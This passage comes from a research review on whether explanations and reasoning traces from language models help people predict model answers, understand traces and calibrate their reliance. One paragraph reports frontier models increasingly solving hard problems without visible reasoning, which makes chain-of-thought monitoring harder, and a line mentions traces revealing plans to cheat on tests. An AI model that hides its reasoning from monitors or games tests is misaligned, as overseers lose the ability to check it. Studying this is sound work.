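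A model can give a sensible reason for an answer that doesn't help a reader predict its other answers. In one case, Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the beginning of the list, the model always picked it, and wrote in its reasoning trace that the show had been a big hit. That reason would lead a reader to expect the same choice wherever the show appeared in the list. But when the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies.

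The studies also differ in what predictors saw when they were given no explanation. Mayne and colleagues showed them only the model's answer, such as "yes, this patient has heart disease". Karvonen and colleagues showed them the whole conversation, including a reply that could be several paragraphs long. A long reply often contains some of the model's reasoning, which leaves less for a separate explanation to add.

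Which result matters more depends on why someone wants an explanation. A hospital that uses a model for routine decisions about patients is in a similar position to Mayne and colleagues' predictors. A user who asks a model why it just did something strange is closer to the situation Karvonen and colleagues studied, and people probably want explanations most in that situation.

The studies also disagree about self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it after the same training. But the study tested yes-or-no predictions, so it doesn't rule out the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found in written explanations.

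### Reasoning traces and leaked answers

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found that reasoning traces helped GPT-5 mini predict other models' answers far more than post-hoc explanations did. For each of three small models, GPT-5 mini saw the model's answer to one question about a passage of text and predicted its answer to another. Reasoning traces increased the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while post-hoc explanations increased it by 3 to 4.

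Other researchers haven't found this advantage. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth saw a clear difference between the two kinds of explanation. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations models wrote for users were more helpful than their reasoning traces, at least for the Qwen models. The traces were about five times as long, so the important details may have been harder to find.

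The large gains in the passage study may come partly from reasoning traces that revealed the answers. In one published example, GPT-5 mini had to predict how a model would answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The trace it received already included the fact that the passage didn't mention such an office, so GPT-5 mini didn't need to understand the model to correctly predict that it would give no answer.

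Traces also helped GPT-5 mini predict the answers of models that hadn't written them. Llama 3's traces improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that would help predict any of the models' answers.

The same study tested whether fluent writing helps. A stiff template that quoted the most influential sentence in the passage improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose, the improvement shrank to about 2 points, though a human reader might well have preferred that version.

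### Can models stand in for people?

Chen and colleagues found early evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for people when testing explanations. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.49 and 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the task was to judge what an explanation logically implied, which is close to a reading test. Predicting what a model will actually answer is harder, and people may go about it in different ways.

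Hong and Roth also had two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, make predictions with and without explanations. Explanations increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. These gains aren't directly comparable, because people had to answer every question, while the models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer.

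One set of results shows how much this matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had also written:

| | Without reasoning trace | With reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it was willing to answer | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 47.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct, out of the questions it answered | 84.3% | 88.2% |

Overall accuracy rose by 33 points, mostly because the model answered more questions. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, which is half as much. (A few of the published figures must also contain errors, because they show a model getting more questions right than it answered.)

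The models' individual predictions didn't match people's very well either. Random yes-or-no guesses would match 50% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as the human participants 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the published figures average about 57% in both rounds.

Low agreement is partly what one would expect when people are often wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and people are right 62% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

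0.80 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.38 ≈ 57%

This is close to the observed figures, which suggests that the models weren't making the same mistakes as people. Hong and Roth don't report how often two people agreed, so it's hard to know how much of the disagreement is specific to models. But models that don't make the same mistakes as people are of little use in place of people for finding out which explanations are misleading to people.

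The choice of predictor can reverse a result. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, the trained explanations would look helpful if tested only with weak predictors and harmful if tested only with strong ones. Nobody has established which of these predictors, if any, responds to explanations as people do, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* does not answer this question.

Model predictors are still useful for comparing many explanations cheaply and for finding cases like the swerving car, which researchers can then show to people. They are also suitable when another model will read the explanation, as in automated monitoring. But researchers can't tell from their accuracy whether an explanation makes people overconfident, which was the largest change in Hong and Roth's study.

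## Do people read a reasoning trace the way the model uses it?

People apparently don't read a reasoning trace the way the model uses it. When they were asked which earlier sentence in a trace had shaped a later one, they did barely better than guessing. But the test also counts changes caused by filler phrases, so a low score doesn't mean that people misunderstand traces as a whole. Other studies suggest that a trace can read like a careful calculation even if its steps don't support the answer, or if the model would have given the same answer without the trace.

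### Deleting one sentence at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, first worked out which sentences the model depended on. They took a finished trace, deleted one sentence, kept all the others up to a chosen point, and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, they concluded that the original depended on the deleted one. In symbols, sentence t depends on an earlier sentence c if

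M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

M is the next sentence the model writes, q is the question it is answering, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". Sentence c can't come directly before t, because the model would then write the deleted sentence again.

The researchers set the model to always continue the same text in the same way, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and ratings of 8 or more as no change, and left out the rest. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes.

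The traces came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solving 15 easy maths word problems. Each test question showed a trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four changed the target when deleted, and participants had to pick it. As a hint, they saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered the same 50 questions. They answered 29.0% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People with more education or more experience with AI did no better.

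Taking the most popular answer helped somewhat. When at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, they were right about 40% of the time. That figure is rough because participants agreed that much on few questions.

Participants were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, below the 25% expected from guessing. They may have read Qwen3's traces in a consistent but mistaken way, as people seemed to do with saliency maps in the Ms. Pac-Man survey. But each figure comes from only about 25 questions, so a few with tempting wrong answers could have brought the Qwen3 average below chance.

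### The sprints question

In one question, the model had to work out how far James runs in a week if he does 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. The four marked sentences were:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: an announcement that it would first look at the components

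After one more sentence about the number of sprints came the target: "Each sprint is 60 meters."

The right answer is C. Without it, the model began "So first, maybe I should find" instead of restating the distance at that point. B looks like the obvious answer because it's the only marked sentence that mentions the distance, but the model still restated the distance without it, presumably because the 60 metres was also in the original problem.

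The deletion test therefore measures whether the model *needed* a sentence, which isn't quite the same as using it. If a fact appears in two places, deleting either copy may change nothing, even if the model draws on both. In a question about sheep, for example, most people chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. This counted as wrong, but the model had repeated the fact just before the target, so it didn't need the first copy.

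### Content or wording?

In three of the nine questions the paper prints in full, the right answer is a filler sentence. In one of them, the model had calculated the price of 16 glasses and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted "Okay, let's see" from the start of the trace, 17 sentences earlier, the model began to state its conclusion instead. The deleted sentence contained no information about the problem. Perhaps the chatty opening made the model more likely to question itself later.

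This effect is real, and it could matter to someone checking a wrong answer. But people who fail to guess it may still have understood the calculation.

The test can also count a delay as a change. In a question about an interrupted download, the right answer was the model's statement that it would break the problem into parts. When the researchers deleted that statement, the model wrote a very similar one in place of the target sentence. The model might have written the original target a few sentences later, but the test covered only the next sentence.

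For both of these reasons, the score may underestimate how well people understand traces. The hints, however, may have raised the score. At least half of the participants got the right answer on four of the printed questions, and in all four the hint refers back to the content of the deleted sentence. For example, the deleted sentence was "Let me calculate 25% of 16", and the hint began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25". People could have matched the words without understanding how the trace worked.

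The settings that prevent random variation also make the test very sensitive. If the model is almost equally likely to continue in two ways, a tiny change to the text can switch it from one to the other. Researchers could learn more by generating many continuations with and without each sentence and comparing how often the target appears, much as Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 replies to each request. They could also swap one filler phrase for another to see whether the exact wording matters. Without a new experiment, they could score the questions with factual answers separately from those with filler answers to see how much the filler lowered the score.

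### What the score means for a whole trace

Levy and colleagues conclude that readers should investigate a trace rather than take it at face value. Their result supports this most strongly when someone uses one part of a trace to explain another. Suppose a coding agent notes that a failing test involves a European date, and later decides to swap the day and month. A developer would naturally conclude that the note led to the decision. Participants were poor at this kind of inference, so the developer could test the conclusion by deleting the note and rerunning the model.

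The result is weaker evidence about other uses of a trace. A reader can check the arithmetic, predict the model's answer, or notice a plan to cheat on a test without knowing which sentence influenced which.

The study also measured only direct effects on a single sentence. In the sprints trace, sentence B may have influenced the sentence just before the target, which may then have influenced the target. The researchers kept that intermediate sentence in place, so they would have missed any such indirect effect. A change in the target sentence also doesn't imply a change in the answer. Both models solved all of these problems correctly, and they could probably have reached the same answers with slightly different reasoning.

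There is no human baseline either, because researchers can't delete one thought from a person's reasoning and have the person continue as if it had never occurred. So it's unclear whether people understand the connections in other people's reasoning much better than those in a model's.

### Readable traces and useful traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people how easy traces were to follow, and separately tested how useful the same kinds of trace were for training other models. The tasks gave a list of facts about a person and asked which events happened at the same time. The researchers compared four kinds of text:

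- raw traces from DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o mini
- post-hoc explanations based on the traces, also by GPT-4o mini
- short, correct traces that a program built from the relevant facts

For the training test, they trained four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of text. For the ratings, 25 people per kind of text read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

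| Text | Could follow each step | Mental demand | Frustration | Value for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw traces | 3.46 | 4.65 | 4.58 | Best for three of the four models |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 2.87 | 2.04 | In between |
| Post-hoc explanations | 4.28 | 2.92 | 2.42 | In between |
| Program-built traces | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 | Among the worst |

The raw traces were the most useful for training but the hardest to read. The program-built traces were the easiest to follow and among the least useful for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and write separate explanations for users.

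Length may explain much of this pattern. Raw traces are long, which tires readers but gives a model more worked reasoning to learn from. The study didn't compare texts of equal length, so it can't show that being hard to read makes a trace more useful. The training results also come from other models that learned from the traces, so they are only indirect evidence of how DeepSeek-R1 used them.

The exact ratings should be read with some caution. The difference in mental demand between raw traces and summaries is almost two points, which is oddly large for a result that was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The paper also gives the number of participants as 100 in some places and 125 in another. But the raw traces scored significantly worse than each of the other texts on every measure of interpretability.

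All these measures were subjective. For "predictability", participants rated whether they could anticipate the next steps, but they never had to predict one. For "faithfulness", they rated whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it matched the facts they had been given. Neither rating shows whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

Users could therefore find a separate explanation easier to read but learn less about the model from it. GPT-4o mini wrote its summaries from DeepSeek-R1's text, without access to the computation behind it. A good summary would also leave out phrases like "Okay, let's see", even though these sometimes changed what the models in the deletion study wrote next.

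### Right answers with invalid traces

Ordinary prose is hard to check with a program, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial maths problems whose solutions follow a fixed format. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on problems that take up to 15 operations and tested them on problems that take up to 23.

In one problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ and 21 of another, and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. The correct step in the trace for finding the total number of organs in a manatee is to add the two organ counts, which gives 16 because the arithmetic wraps around at 23. A step that adds 18 to the number of manatees in a salt marsh gives the same total but uses the wrong quantity.

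The researchers' program catches such mistakes by checking that the trace defines every quantity before using it, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. A trace that passes all four checks is valid.

On problems like those in training, the models were nearly always right and their traces were nearly always valid. On the hardest problems, they were right 58.0% of the time, and 31.6% of those correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of these invalid traces failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, so a person who checked only the format and arithmetic would miss the error. These figures don't measure how well people find errors in traces.

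Some of the failures are less serious than they sound. The manatee problem states that the two quantities are equal, so a lenient teacher might accept either. Some correct answers were probably lucky, since a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time.

Two further experiments changed the training traces. Some models learned from traces taken from different problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, but they correctly answered 82% of problems of the lengths they were trained on. Most of their correct answers were on short problems, and their accuracy fell to about 20% on problems with 15 operations. The models could apparently solve short problems without a relevant trace, but not long ones.

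Other models trained on correct traces with 10% of the text shuffled. They also never wrote a valid trace, but they got 60.1% of the hardest problems right, about the same as the models trained on clean traces. With 30% shuffled, accuracy on these problems dropped to 27.8%. A trace that no reader would accept as a proof can evidently help a model a lot, though shuffling too much of the text reduces that help.

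Puduppully and colleagues point out that they tested whether traces are valid, not whether they are faithful. A model could reason well internally and write an invalid trace, or write a perfect proof that played no part in its answer. Their models were also far smaller than those people use, so the 31.6% shouldn't be applied to other models. The more general warning is that traces became less reliable as the problems got harder than those in training. People are especially likely to want a trace for an unfamiliar problem, where they can't easily judge the answer themselves.

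### Answers that come before the reasoning

Interrupting a trace is another way to find out what it contributes. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model answer before it wrote any reasoning, then stopped it after every sentence of its trace and made it answer immediately. Suppose its successive answers to a multiple-choice question are C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, D. The researchers treat B as a brief flip and the switch to D as the last real change, so the sentences after that switch didn't change the answer.

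Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its answer in only 32% of cases, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. But the results depended heavily on the task. The table shows how often the model's answer stayed the same from start to finish, ignoring brief flips.

| Task | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% |
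| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% |
| Maths problems with numeric answers | 23.5% |

The title is therefore too sweeping for maths, where the answer usually did change during the reasoning. It fits tool choice, the task most relevant to language-model agents, much better. The model would nearly always have picked the same tool without writing a paragraph that weighs up several, though such a paragraph may read like the process of choosing one.

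An early answer doesn't make the later reasoning false. A person might guess the result of a sum and then work it out properly, and the working would still be a good reason to believe the result. The later text might also have changed the answer if it had uncovered a mistake. But a reader who assumes the model was undecided until the last line will often be wrong. Datta and colleagues also trained a simple detector to stop the model once its answer had settled. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

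The models in that study had at most 30 billion parameters, and the largest models can do much more without writing anything down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models did it with problems that would take the student 6 minutes. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without a trace, so the gap will probably grow.

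A test built on traces covers only the reasoning a model writes down. If the model doesn't need the trace, people could understand every sentence of it and still not know how the model reached its answer. Researchers can partly allow for this by first having the model answer without a trace, then reporting results separately for the problems it can and can't solve that way.

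## Do reasoning traces help people trust correct outputs and doubt wrong ones?

Reasoning traces make people accept more of a model's outputs, but there is little evidence that they help people reject the wrong ones. In the study below that counted both kinds of mistake, people who saw traces rejected fewer correct answers but still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. In some experiments, explanations reduced overreliance by making an answer quick to check, though the clearest of these experiments used mazes rather than language models.

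### Counting both kinds of mistake

Trust is an attitude, such as the belief that a system will do its job, while reliance is a choice to accept or reject what the system produces. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that the two do not always match. Someone may trust a system mostly because it agrees with them, or distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

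A person can accept or reject an output, and the output can be right or wrong:

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| Person rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Researchers can turn the two kinds of mistake into rates:

overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

underreliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

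Average trust can rise while calibration gets worse. Suppose a coding agent proposes 20 changes, 10 right and 10 wrong. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 6 of the right changes and 3 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 7 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. The reviewer now accepts 13 changes instead of 9 and would probably report more trust on a questionnaire. But the reviewer also makes 9 mistakes instead of 7, because the overreliance rate (the share of wrong changes accepted) doubles from 30% to 60%, while the underreliance rate (the share of right changes rejected) only falls from 40% to 30%.

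Neither rate is enough alone, since a person who rejects every output has an overreliance rate of zero. Accuracy can also mislead. If a system is right 95% of the time, someone who accepts all its outputs will be right 95% of the time without judging any of them.

It also helps to know what people would have decided by themselves, because a person who accepts a wrong answer may have been misled or may have been about to make the same mistake. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 therefore asked people to decide once before they saw the AI's advice and again afterwards. Ten of the 22 looked at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, and measured how often people switched when the AI was right and how often they kept their own answer when it was wrong.

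### Higher trust in a brittle game player

XRL researchers have mostly measured trust with ratings, although the study of policy updates also checked whether people handed control to better agents. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) shows why ratings aren't enough.

Their agent played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player scores points by moving along the lines of a board while avoiding enemies. The agent looked skilful, and sometimes seemed to hide until an enemy had passed. But when the researchers removed a single enemy, the agent played significantly worse on average. It had apparently learned to use the enemies as signals for how to move.

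The researchers built an interface to help people see when they could trust the agent. A graph, with a short text interpreting it, showed how badly the agent was misjudging its future score and how far the current situation was from anything in its training. The interface also showed how the agent would do if the board changed slightly. A green border meant the agent would earn more than 75% of its usual score, and a red border meant it would earn less.

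Eighteen people watched three agents play, some with this interface and some with only the video. The abstract reports a statistically significant increase in both trust and acceptance. In the results section, however, trust averaged 3.32 out of 5 with explanations and 2.60 without, which isn't a significant difference (p = 0.058). That p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. The difference in acceptance was significant (4.02 compared with 2.67, p = 0.03). But the acceptance questions were about whether the interface was useful for understanding how the agent would perform, so it isn't surprising that people preferred an interface with information about this to one without any.

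Druce and colleagues didn't test whether the trust was deserved, because they never compared people's ratings with how well the agents played. A good explanation of such a brittle agent might well have lowered trust. One item on the trust questionnaire asked whether participants could judge when to trust the agent, but this recorded only their own opinion, and the researchers averaged it with the other items. The closest they came to a test was a separate task, in which participants looked at 36 still images from the game and predicted how well each agent would do. People with explanations did only slightly better, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

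### Traces that people can't check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether people could tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. The questions came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers recruited people who had finished high school because they would know some maths, physics and chemistry but would probably be unable to solve the problems themselves.

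Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw the raw reasoning trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation that argued for the answer, or one that argued both for and against it. The published figures imply these rates:

| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct judgements |
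|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53% | 39% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 55% | 24% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 52% | 35% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 58% | 25% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 47% | 32% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures don't fit this conclusion well. People who saw traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers but only 2 points more of the wrong ones, whereas persuasion alone would have raised both by similar amounts. Their judgements were also as accurate as those of people who saw two-sided explanations.

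People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw reasoning traces, but they also rejected more right ones. Showing both sides is therefore better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as is often the case in medicine.

Each overreliance or underreliance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so a gap of a few points means little, and even the 6.6-point improvement in accuracy with traces could be due to chance. People in every group misjudged about two in five answers or more.

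*Confirmation bias* (2025) offers some further support for showing both sides. When the model's guess was wrong, people who saw its arguments for each of two possible answers were more accurate than people who saw no arguments (p < 0.001). This result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the study found no evidence that people who interacted with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

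### When people know something the model doesn't

People should rely less on a model if they have important information that it lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether reasoning traces get in the way of this. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and predicted whether each candidate should be hired. The right answer depended on three ratings, combined roughly as follows:

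score = education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

The higher the score, the more likely "hire" was to be correct. Participants and the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, learned from the same ten past decisions. For the first 20 candidates, both had only the ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, the most important of the three ratings, and the researchers told them that the model couldn't see it.

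Participants always made their own decision before they saw the model's recommendation, then made a final one. They earned money for each correct decision. One group saw the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. Another saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw three lines of reasoning.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the model, same information | Agreement with the model, extra information | Improvement in accuracy from extra information |
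|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Everyone relied on the model less once they had the extra information, as good calibration requires. But people who saw reasoning adjusted less, and agreed with the model about 4 points more often than people who saw none, even though they knew the model lacked the most important rating. The amount of reasoning made no clear difference.

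Some of the additional agreement must have been with correct recommendations, so it can't all be counted as overreliance. The last column is stronger evidence of harm, but Chen, Gao and Liang also report that when people had the same information as the model, showing them its reasoning modestly improved their accuracy. People who start out more accurate have less to gain, so a smaller improvement doesn't by itself show that they ended up less accurate than the people who saw no reasoning.

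The experiment is still good evidence against the common hope that people will read a model's reasoning trace, notice what it has left out and correct for it. Participants didn't even have to notice what was missing, because the researchers told them.

### Flawed reasoning in a confident tone

In the hiring experiment, the model's reasoning could be sensible and still lead to the wrong recommendation. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied traces whose reasoning was itself flawed. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the model on seven-point scales.

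The researchers left some traces intact and added one of three flaws to others. An omission removed an important step or premise, a contradiction made the trace conflict with itself, and a hallucination added a detail that wasn't in the picture or text.

| Trace | Said there was an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
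| Hallucination | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Park and colleagues emphasize that people often trust flawed reasoning, but the table also shows some calibration. Trust fell by about a point when the trace contained a contradiction or a hallucination. Even for intact traces, trust was below the midpoint of the scale, so the paper's phrase "blind trust" is too strong for the average participant.

People's main weakness was in spotting omissions, which most of them missed. Omissions were also the most common flaw in traces from six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of them. But an omission isn't always a mistake. Speakers often leave out obvious premises, and a reader who fills in the missing step may be right to see no error.

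People who noticed the flaw reported much less trust than those who missed it, with average ratings of 1.99 and 3.12. The second rating was almost the same as for the intact traces. The researchers didn't control who noticed the flaw, so part of this gap may exist because people who already distrusted the model were more likely to report an error.

The researchers also changed the tone of the traces, but not the argument, by adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" or "clearly" and "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged traces, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Trust ratings, in the same order, were 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 and did not differ significantly, so measuring only trust would not have revealed this effect of tone.

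It's less certain that a confident tone made people worse at finding errors. The percentages for tone seem to include intact traces, since they average about 46%, while people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed traces. A confident tone may have made people less willing to report an error in any trace, flawed or intact, which would mean more missed errors but also fewer false alarms. In separate figures for each type of flaw, tone seems to have mattered most for omissions, which gives some support to Park and colleagues' interpretation.

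### Which format helps people find an error?

A user who notices that an answer is wrong may also need to know which step to fix. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how well users can do this. Participants who think an answer is wrong give feedback on the faulty step, and the researchers count how often the feedback leads the model to a correct answer.

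*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared how well people could find the faulty step in solutions presented in different formats. Fifty people, recruited through university classes, read GPT-5's solutions to school maths problems, factual questions and logic puzzles. GPT-5 had attempted each problem in six formats, and the researchers kept only 27 problems that it got right in all six.

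One format was a plain step-by-step trace. In another, called Plan-and-Solve, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. In Least-to-Most, it splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. The researchers then planted a single error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, in 42 of the solutions.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful overall | False alarms on correct traces | Located the planted error |
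|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Least-to-Most | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Majority vote of several traces | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Plain traces did best on both measures of error-finding, while the most popular format, Plan-and-Solve, did much worse. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences poorly predict which format helps them.

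The percentages come from small samples. The last column counts only people who pointed to a particular step. Of these, 21 of 22 chose the right step in plain traces, compared with 12 of 21 in Plan-and-Solve traces. That gap is probably too large to be luck, but the difference in false alarms, 2 of 26 compared with 5 of 26, could easily be luck. People were about equally likely to realize that a flawed trace contained an error (22 of 24 with plain traces and 23 of 24 with Plan-and-Solve). Plan-and-Solve readers may have chosen the wrong step more often because a mistake in a plan also appears when the model carries the plan out, which gives them two plausible steps to blame. Because the errors in these two formats came from only six problems, a few unusually easy or hard ones could have affected the result a lot.

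Participants' preferences sometimes matched their performance more closely. They most often chose Least-to-Most as the easiest format for seeing where reasoning went wrong, and it had the second-highest score for locating errors. However, it also had the most false alarms.

The trust ratings that Lim and colleagues collected can't measure calibration, although the researchers also present them as evidence about it. The researchers planted errors only in the error-finding problems, and participants rated their trust on a separate problem, where every trace led to a correct answer and had no planted error. On a five-point scale of willingness to rely on the reasoning, plain traces averaged 4.04 and Plan-and-Solve 3.88. High trust is appropriate for correct traces, so these high ratings are, if anything, a good sign. To measure calibration, the researchers would need to ask the same question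 about the flawed traces and check how much lower the ratings are.

### When explanations reduce overreliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that overreliance on AI isn't inevitable, and that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation that takes as long to check as the original task saves no effort, so people may as well accept the answer or do the task themselves.

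Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where following a line is far quicker than searching for a route, but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Writing out the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") didn't reduce overreliance in mazes of any size, presumably because the list took so much effort to follow. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

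In the most extreme version, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject an answer when the mistake is obvious. The colour change is less useful as a design, because the software had to detect where the path crossed a wall and could have withheld the answer instead.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a similar argument about explanations in general. They collected results from 29 combinations of study and task and asked when people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In five cases, the explanation let people verify the answer, and the team did better in all five. In the other 24, the team did better in only three, and in those it did just as well with the AI's recommendation and confidence score but no explanation. Fok and Weld were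 sorting studies that had already been published, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Still, it fits the maze results and helps explain why highlighting the words that influenced a classifier so rarely improves decisions, since knowing which words mattered doesn't show people whether the answer is right.

Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. A highlighted path through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit another way. The same is true of a reasoning trace that contains a valid proof. Faithfulness still matters to someone who wants to predict the model or find out why it failed.

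Reasoning traces range from easy to nearly impossible to check. The solutions in Lim and colleagues' study had about four steps, and most participants could tell that something was wrong. In Palod and colleagues' study, the traces were for problems that participants couldn't solve, and overreliance stayed above 50%. Traces and summaries seemed to help most there when participants were familiar with the problem, as this account would predict. But unlike the wrong paths in the mazes, which all crossed a visible wall, a language model's wrong answer can come with a trace that looks correct to an ordinary reader.

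Designers can also make people think harder instead of making checking easier. One method, cognitive forcing, makes people wait or commit to an answer before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct advice. People in that experiment performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

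Sources can also make answers easier to check. According to Palod and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Kim and others found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Yet models often mention evidence without providing it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed recorded conversations between people and chatbots, including 368,644 exchanges in which the user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The chatbot appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of these exchanges, but the records contained a link or other source in only 1.46%.

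Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those exchanges. When a reasoning trace was visible, users leaned towards disputing the answer in one collection of conversations and towards asking for evidence in the other. The records don't show which answers were right or whether users checked them elsewhere, so they can't be used to measure how often people relied on a wrong one.

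## Do agent traces and summaries help people catch errors in long tasks?

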